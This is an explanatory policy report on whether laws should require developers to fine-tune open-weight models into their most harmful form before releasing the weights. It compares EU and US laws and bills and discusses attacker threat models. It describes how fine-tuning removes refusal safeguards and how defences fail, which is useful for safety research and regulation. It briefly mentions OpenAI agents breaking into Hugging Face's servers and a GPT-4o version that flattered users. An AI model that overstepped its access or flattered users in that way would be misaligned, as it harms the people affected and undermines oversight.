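# Worst-case fine-tuning tests as a legal condition for publishing model weights

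## Open weights, fine-tuning and the case for testing a modified model

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Before releasing one, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains the model to be as harmful as a specified attacker could make it and then measures what the modified model can do. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, did much of this voluntarily before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Some policy proposals would make the test a legal condition of release, so that a developer could not publish a capable model's weights until it had run the test and disclosed the result. Whether that is a good rule depends on what an attacker can do with published weights and how much of that a developer can find out beforehand.

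### Weights and their publication

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called parameters, or weights. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as the billions of values that training adjusts and that represent a model's knowledge. When someone types a question, the program computes a reply from the words and the weights in a long chain of arithmetic, so changing the weights changes the replies.

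The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online, often on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, telling CBS News that some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home and do whatever you want with it.

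"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for questions of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats access to the weights as the key to repurposing a model and is sceptical of licences. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

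A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way. Users were downloading that model, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written, and the existing copies would still work if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

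Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people ask, close an abuser's account or make anyone install a corrected version. Users can easily switch off any filter shipped with the model. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, recently disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News notes that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees.

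Open weights are attractive because of the same lack of central control. Researchers can examine the model's internals, and organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on some closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

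*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework calls for pre-release evaluation to trigger precautions at a lower level of ability than for a closed model. The developer of a closed model can act on what it learns after launch, but anything an open-weight developer discovers then comes too late to change the decision to release.

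### What fine-tuning does to a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous body of text, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage. Later stages shape how it uses that knowledge. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers have it attempt tasks and adjust it towards the attempts that score well.

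None of this prevents later changes to the weights. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. A company might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that the model drafts in the house style. But refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so further training can change them too, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets has weakened safety guardrails, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage.

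*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, describes two ways an attacker could fine-tune a model to make it more dangerous. (LLM stands for large language model.) Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with requests it would otherwise decline, and can leave its abilities roughly unchanged. Domain-specific capability training tries to make the model better at a dangerous subject. Someone who fine-tunes a model for general science or cybersecurity work may also raise a dangerous ability without intending to.

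Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability, whether by training, tools, prompting or repeated attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brings out and the ability someone else later brings out. When a model's weights are open, anyone can try to bring out more.

### What earlier release tests missed

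Developers of earlier open-weight models reported how often each model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, grant that these figures are useful but find "one key flaw" in them, which is that they describe the released version, whereas a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first.

A model can score very differently before and after fine-tuning. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version of gpt-oss scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it could have written. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model scored above the company's baseline for human experts on the same questions, though it fell short of experts on other tests. A developer could have met a rule that required only "safety results" by reporting the first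 score.

Testing a fine-tuned model is the obvious remedy, but a tester might want to learn two separate things from it. One is durability, meaning whether the safe behaviour survives further training. The other is remaining ability, meaning how much harm someone could do with the model once the safe behaviour has gone.

Safety training usually does not survive malicious fine-tuning, even with defences designed to protect it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six representative defences of this kind on four open-weight models. Earlier evaluations had typically given the attacker a fixed amount of training, but this study continued past that point, as a real attacker with the weights could. In all 72 runs with a defence in place, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. The defences could delay or disrupt this process, but in most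 cases the resistance did not last.

Researchers who propose defences also tend to report better results than others can reproduce. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for measuring resistance to tampering, cites earlier work observing that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, while second-party testers have found resistance to several hundred at most. A step is one small adjustment of the weights. In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice also tested whether safeguards hold.

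Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a practical defence can at best make the work onerous. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. But once someone has made a modified copy, they can pass it on to many people who have neither. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for models that someone has modified to remove refusals.

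A durability test required for release would give much the same result for nearly every model. Suppose an official receives two accurate reports, each stating that fine-tuning removed a model's refusals. One is a small model that could give a trained chemist no new information, and the other could give a novice serious help with a weapon. The official could not tell from these reports which release to worry about.

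Remaining ability varies from model to model, depending on the scale and quality of the training and on what the training data contained. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering dangerous biology out of the pre-training data greatly reduced what the model knew about it, and others, including OpenAI's on gpt-oss, in which filtering achieved little. Because the results can differ in this way, a release decision could reasonably depend on measuring the remaining ability.

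The durability of safeguards still matters. If a model proves dangerous once its refusals are gone, the risk depends partly on how difficult they are to remove, so a defence that makes removal much harder has some value. Durability and capability also overlap when a developer has relied on filtering the training data, because the tester then has to ask whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. Wallace and colleagues concede that further pre-training on the filtered-out documents might have increased gpt-oss's dangerous capabilities more than their own method did.

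### From a voluntary test to a legal precondition

A worst-case fine-tuning test measures a model's remaining ability. The worst case depends on the threat model, a stated description of the attacker's skill, money, computing power, data, time and aim. OpenAI's paper, which calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning, assumed an attacker with strong technical knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. If the developer had assumed a poorer attacker, the worst case would have been milder. The measurements are also mostly indirect. Developers rely on proxy evaluations, harmless tests whose scores they take as a sign of a harmful ability. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the model's abilities, including small training sets and simple tools. It is safer to read a result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

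A legal precondition is something a person must do, or a state of affairs that must hold, before an act becomes lawful, in this case publishing the weights. Much regulation instead penalises harm or non-compliance afterwards. Penalties still give a developer reason to be careful, but fining the publisher of a dangerous open-weight model does not undo its release.

"Mandatory testing" can refer to quite different obligations:

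- A duty to test obliges the developer to carry out the work. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer has still complied, and could publish the weights the same afternoon.
- A duty to publish the results obliges it to tell outsiders what it found. Customers, rivals and officials can then react, and the prospect of their reaction may change the developer's mind, but the law itself does not stand in the way of release.
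- A duty to pass makes release depend on the result. It requires a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which further safeguards become necessary, and somebody with the authority to decide whether the model has reached it.

If a law required developers to publish safety test results but didn't specify the test, a developer could comply by reporting only refusal rates. Outsiders would have to guess whether a developer had made a serious attempt at the fine-tuning test if the law required the test but not publication of the results.

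Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals aimed mainly at the US federal government, recommends that large developers test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, and publish a summary of the results. It offers only a range of options for a power to block releases, because it sees much room for debate about how to design one. One option would let an agency act where an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from models "as deployed", even with "active safeguards" taken into account. That wording fits closed models better than open ones. Once the weights are published, each user decides which safeguards are active, and the proposed remedy of restricting access to a model already in use would have almost no effect.

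Without a common rule, each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe to release. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They give the example of Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one.

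Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, which is close to a duty to pass a test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. The US administration has gone less far. Quartz (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an executive order calling for voluntary government access to models before release.

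Opposition to special limits on open weights is widespread in the industry. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Microsoft counts more than 270 signatories. They include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

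The disagreement over testing itself may be smaller than this line-up suggests. The signatories argue against prohibition and do not mention a mandatory test before release, although they would presumably regard a test expensive enough to deter releases as a restriction. OpenAI signed the letter a year after running such a test on its own model. Amodei asks for tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks without specifying whether the tester should fine-tune the model first. That omission might not matter much for a closed model, but for an open-weight model, whether the tester fine-tunes it determines whether the result describes the version an attacker would use.

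## What laws and bills require before weights are published

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two main laws in force for the most capable AI models, and neither requires adversarial fine-tuning tests before weights are published. A voluntary European code comes closest, because a developer that follows it would struggle to justify skipping the test for an open-weight model. The American bills that deal most directly with open weights leave the choice of test to the developer or to a government department.

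### The texts and their status

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties are heavier for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice describing how a developer can meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. A developer that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

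SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended to copy much of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, lists these two and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related state statutes on frontier safety.

Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S.2938, with Senator Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a long bill that also covered jobs and research. They developed the shorter *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from that draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*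 (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the shorter bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July. MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and that it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and, citing Politico, that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July text would stop states imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. Trahan's new version would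 override only state laws that are less strict.

| Text and status | Covers publishing weights? | Must the tester alter the model? | Who tests | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) and Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Act: not stated. Code: in effect yes, where attackers could fine-tune | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Code: no release until the risk is acceptable. Act: Commission can restrict or recall the model |
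| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, under a general definition of deployment | No | Developer | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Developer decides under its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, as in SB 53 | No | Developer | Much as in SB 53 | Developer decides under its own framework |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Yes, names the release of weights | Not stated | Developer; licensed auditors review its work | Risk assessments and results | Auditors recommend corrections |
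| FRONTIER Act (in committee; under revision) | Yes, names the release of weights | Not stated | Developer; licensed auditors review the largest firms | Risk assessments and results, with redactions | Emergency order if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| S.2938 (introduced 2025) | Yes, names open-source release | Not stated; tests must match real jailbreaks | Energy Department | No public report on each model | No bar on release |
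| American AI Security Act (in committee) | Applies before initial release | Not stated in MeriTalk's account | National Security Agency (NSA) | No publication duty reported | Release generally depends on adopting the NSA's recommendations |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes, the test plan had to address later modifications | Developer, with outside audits | Redacted safety protocol | Release unlawful if the risk was unreasonable |
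| US voluntary framework (August 2026) | No, exempts open-weight models | Not applicable | Government, if the developer agrees | Framework unpublished | No power to block |

### When publishing weights triggers a duty

SB 53's main reporting duty applies when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to others for purposes that include modifying and copying it. Publishing weights clearly counts as deployment, and an open-weight developer owes the same report as a company that opens a chatbot to the public.

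The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act define deployment in similar words, but both also give "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, alongside enabling a new fine-tuning capability. A developer that had sold access to a closed model and then decided to publish its weights would therefore have to write a new report. However, the definition covers only a change that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, so a developer might argue that publishing a weak model's weights does not require one. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the criteria.

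S.2938 addresses open release most directly. It defines deployment as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Publishing only the weights would presumably also count, even if the developer keeps its training data and code private, because the downloaded copy is outside its custody.

The AI Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very capable open-weight model must meet the same evaluation requirements as the developer of a closed one.

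These requirements depend mainly on how much computation was used to train the model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the two Obernolte–Trahan texts apply above 10²⁶ operations. The Hawley bill also uses a computing threshold. Biometric Update reports, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

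The American threshold is probably too high to cover gpt-oss. OpenAI reports in its model card that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so training used at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 per cent of the threshold. OpenAI could publish the same model today without having to report on it under SB 53, although it tested the model because it thought a malicious version might be dangerous.

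The thresholds also determine the duties of anyone who alters a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning that removes refusals uses far less. S.2938 is vaguer and treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce as a developer. A hobbyist who removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result might then have the same duty to cooperate with the Energy Department as the company that trained the model, which would be very hard to enforce.

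### Which version of the model the test covers

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It does not specify whether testers may or must change the weights, so a developer reading only the Act could plausibly think that having people write hostile prompts is enough.

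The Code of Practice goes further. Its appendix on model evaluations commits signatories to elicitation strong enough to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. It lists fine-tuning as one technique, along with prompting, additional computing power and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Signatories' elicitation must at least match what the misuse actors relevant to the scenario being assessed could realistically achieve.

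Since an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model, a signatory would normally have to fine-tune it too before it could claim to have matched the attacker. However, the code does not state this as a rule about open weights, and "realistic" is open to wide interpretation. One developer might assume the attacker is a graduate student with a rented chip, another might assume a state laboratory, and both could say they had followed the code.

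The code separately requires signatories to make their safety mitigations robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, taking their release strategy into account. Because fine-tuning can undo refusal training, an open-weight developer would in practice have to show that the model is not very dangerous without that training.

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to explain how their testing would assess the risks of post-training modifications. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune a model would have been responsible for the result as a new model. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent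 modified copies from causing critical harm. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, would probably have fallen below them.

SB 1047 didn't prescribe a testing method, so it would not have guaranteed a test like OpenAI's, but it would have made it difficult for developers to report only on the released version. Newsom vetoed the bill on other grounds. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous.

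The RAISE Act once contained a similar provision. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required a testing procedure to assess whether a model could be modified in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed this requirement and replaced most of the act's text with provisions modelled on SB 53.

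SB 53 lets developers choose their testing methods. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a model. It must therefore run a worst-case fine-tuning test if its framework promises one, but the law offers no obvious ground for objecting to a framework that relies on refusal rates instead. The FRONTIER Act would keep this arrangement but let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so officials could later require fine-tuning tests without new legislation.

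S.2938 would have the government do the testing, and it describes the attacker in stronger terms. The Energy Department's tests would have to "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques" and use red teams (people who attack a system to test it) with the expertise of sophisticated malicious actors. Jailbreaking usually means finding a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, which leaves the weights unchanged, so a red team could satisfy that wording without any fine-tuning. But the bill would let the department demand the weights, which would give its testers the access they need to fine-tune the model.

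### Testers, auditors and published results

Nearly all these texts require the developer to test its own model. The Code of Practice also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it.

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act would create licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance and risk mitigation are adequate. An auditor could well ask why a developer had not fine-tuned a model before publishing it, but neither text requires the auditor to repeat the developer's tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would report at least every six months regardless of releases, so a developer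 could publish weights between two reports. The June draft would let officials order an additional audit after a substantial modification, which could include publishing weights. An audit ordered after publication could only inform decisions about the next model.

The two texts also differ on which developers would need auditors. The June draft would have required them for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill would require them only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI would have an annual compliance audit, in which an outside firm checks whether they have followed their own frameworks. A company that publishes excellent open-weight models on a modest budget could fall below both of the bill's thresholds.

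The American texts are strongest in their reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would have to include each catastrophic risk assessment carried out under the developer's framework, with the results. If the report came out at the same time as the weights, outsiders would have no chance to object before anyone downloaded them. The requirement would also cover only assessments the developer had carried out, so a fine-tuning test the developer skipped would not appear.

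The bill has one provision that might cover the worst abuses. It forbids a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its report, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would probably breach this provision if it presented a near-zero score on biological threats, like that of the released gpt-oss, as proof that the model lacked the knowledge when the developer knew the model had refused to answer. Accurately describing the same result as a refusal rate would not breach it, even though the report would be hardly more useful for judging the risk.

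Developers could redact reports to protect trade secrets, their risk-prevention mechanisms or public safety, but would have to explain why. A full account of how a company fine-tuned its model to be more dangerous might help someone do the same. The June draft required developers only to keep the redacted information for five years. The July bill also requires them to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary, so at least one official could see the method. Under the Code of Practice, developers also send their full model report to the AI Office, and need to publish a summary only where this would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

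Two bills would put the government in charge of testing. S.2938 would have the Energy Department run standardised and classified tests and give developers a formal report, with no duty to publish it. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA access to a model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is reasonable for tests that involve weapons knowledge the government keeps secret, but classified testing would make the results almost impossible for outside researchers to check.

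### What follows from a bad result

SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. A large developer must explain how it uses its assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer could find that fine-tuning makes its model seriously dangerous and still legally publish the weights, provided it published a summary of the finding and its own framework did not rule out the release.

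SB 1047 would have gone further by prohibiting developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable critical harm. The RAISE Act had a comparable prohibition until amendments removed it. Both prohibitions would have made release depend on the model's level of risk, but neither specified a test score or capability threshold.

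The Code of Practice has the clearest duty of this kind among current texts. A signatory must set in advance its own limit on the systemic risk it will accept, and may proceed only if the model stays within that limit. The AI Act backs this up with fines, which the Commission has been able to impose on general-purpose model providers since August 2026, and with a power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

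The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have the same weakness if they came after publication. According to Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge an order at a hearing, where the government would have to justify it. An auditor who concluded that a model posed such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. This could work for an open-weight model if the auditor made the referral before publication. But only the very largest developers would have such an auditor, and the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on these grounds.

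The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects open weights, because it includes a model's help with a chemical, biological or cyber weapon only if that assistance "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that whatever an existing open-weight model offers is already publicly available, so publishing an equally capable model adds no catastrophic risk. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. But the bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only to information from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that its drafters did not want developers to excuse one AI model by pointing to another. The two phrases support opposite conclusions, and a court or regulator would have to decide which prevails.

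The July bill would also ease incident reporting for open-weight developers. The June draft counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which a developer would have had to report within 15 days of discovery. Since people routinely modify published models so that they stop refusing requests, an open-weight developer might have had to report an incident soon after every release. The July bill replaces that item with harm that has occurred, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model. It still counts unauthorised modification of weights, but a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has authorised people to modify them.

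S.2938 would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without taking part in the Energy Department's programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. It requires only participation, so a developer that handed over its weights and training data and received an alarming report could still publish the model. The bill asks the department to use what it learns to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licences, so the programme seems intended to gather evidence first.

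MeriTalk reports that under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which it could extend by another 30, and deployment would generally depend on implementing its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Reviews would cover abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which a worst-case fine-tuning test would also measure. The NSA could conceivably recommend that a company keep a model closed. It is unclear whether 60 days would be enough for the agency to both fine-tune a large model properly and evaluate it.

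### Federal policy on open weights

Under both recent administrations, the US government has been reluctant to single out open-weight models for restriction. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report commissioned by President Biden. It concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restricting the publication of weights nor showed that restrictions would never be justified. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, including marginal risks, compare it with set thresholds, and be ready to act if a model crossed them. Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold requires someone to measure what published models can do after fine-tuning, but the report did not make this compulsory for developers.

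Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk. In August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that officials had completed the framework for this voluntary programme and would discuss it with companies at the White House.

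The White House's AI vetting framework will reportedly exempt open-weight models. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, cites unnamed people familiar with a closed-door meeting on 4 August, where officials told leading American companies that the framework would not apply to their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The government had not released the framework and might keep it private, so outsiders did not know its exact wording or whether it had exceptions.

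The officials have only partly explained their reasons on the record. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. The Straits Times describes the exemption as a setback for Dario Amodei, given his call for mandatory testing.

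Since the programme is voluntary, the exemption removes no legal duty, and a Chinese company would have been unlikely to volunteer its model anyway. The exemption matters more for American developers, because a company such as OpenAI could submit its closed flagship model to government testers while publishing an open-weight model that the testers never examine.

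## Choosing the attacker the test should imitate

A law can oblige a developer to fine-tune its model before release, but the test's result will depend on which attacker the developer imitates. Most companies reveal little about this. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI companies' safety policies. One of the most detailed came from the company Magic, which imagined a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million of computing power on an attack against critical infrastructure. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on the subject.

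Zhang argues that nobody can interpret a test result, or compare it with another company's, without knowing which attacker the testers assumed. Zhang proposes that developers write down their assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register the plan for a clinical trial. That would also make it harder for a developer to switch to a weaker attacker after seeing an unfavorable result.

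OpenAI stated its assumptions about the attacker for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong equipment for reinforcement learning. This attacker can collect data on harmful subjects and spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing time, but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch. Zhang's scheme has five levels each for money and technical skill, and OpenAI's attacker would be on the second-highest level of both.

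### Skill

Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal RL techniques to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do. The main reason for such a strict test is to avoid false reassurance. If an inexperienced team fails to make a model dangerous, an official can't tell whether the model or the team's skill was the limiting factor.

The case for a looser setting is partly practical. A small company can publish a capable model without having anything like OpenAI's RL system, and it cannot imitate an attacker more skilled than its own staff, so a rule based on the attacker OpenAI imitated would force it to hire outside specialists. Presumably, few people also have both this level of skill and a wish to cause mass harm, so a test that assumes such an attacker may lead a developer to withhold a model that most attackers could do little with.

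Zhang treats skill at training models and knowledge of the dangerous subject as separate attributes of an attacker. A threat model should also describe both the person who alters the model and the person who uses it, since they may not be the same. In biology, OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns help that would let novices create known biological threats, but Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Their test therefore makes most sense if an expert prepares the model and a novice uses it. In cybersecurity, they expect most of the catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations, so the user is also an expert.

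### Computing budget

Small budgets can buy a surprising amount. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led from Princeton University, took an open-weight model of moderate size and connected it to a scaffold that let it work on hacking exercises. They then tried five ways of improving it:

- giving it more attempts at each exercise
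- letting it work for longer on each attempt
- having it revise its own instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts
- having it redesign the workflow that the scaffold imposed

The researchers gave the model no outside help and limited themselves to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They improved the model's performance by more than 40 per cent relative to a baseline in which it solved 58 per cent of the exercises at the first attempt.

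The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, so the results are weak evidence about serious attacks. The largest gains came from repeated attempts with revised instructions, while the baseline allowed only one attempt. But real attackers can often try again too, so a tester who runs a model once with fixed instructions will underestimate what even people with very little money can do.

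Whether repeated attempts help depends on the target. An attacker can examine a private copy of a program as often as necessary, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group might be able to make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. A stated budget should therefore cover the computing power used to run the model as well as to alter it. Wei and colleagues separate the two, while OpenAI's definition gives a single figure.

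Studies of defences often assume a weaker attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) tests a way of locking a small, safety-critical part of a model, but only against low-budget attackers who train the model on example answers. It excludes attacks that remove or replace the locked part because they require substantially more resources. Zloczower and colleagues instead let their attacker choose the data, the training objective and the number of training steps. Testing against low-budget attackers is a reasonable way to learn whether a defence stops casual misuse, but it is a poor basis for deciding on release because a determined attacker can spend the extra resources.

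The developer has to spend the attacker's budget too, so a high one is expensive. "Seven figures" is also a loose specification, since it covers everything from $1 million to just under $10 million. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $9.5 million at $4.50 an hour, roughly the price in the Princeton-led study. An attacker at the top of OpenAI's range could just afford the computing time to train a comparable model from scratch. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which would add a lot to the cost. Even so, it suggests that a lack of expertise is the main obstacle to building such a model for the richest attacker OpenAI imagines.

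### Data

OpenAI assumed that its attacker could collect specialised data, and its researchers trained on both public and internal datasets. An outsider could not download the internal ones, which makes the simulated attack stronger than many real ones. But OpenAI's data also had gaps, including the lack of any real examples of previously unknown software flaws in its cybersecurity data. An intelligence agency with a private collection of such flaws might do better than OpenAI.

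Wei and colleagues chose the loosest possible setting and gave their attacker no outside information. They reasoned that such information makes it hard to tell whether the risk came from the model or from what was added. This is a serious objection to tests that assume the attacker has generous access to data. If a tester trained a model on a complete account of a dangerous procedure and the model then repeated it, the test would show little about the original weights.

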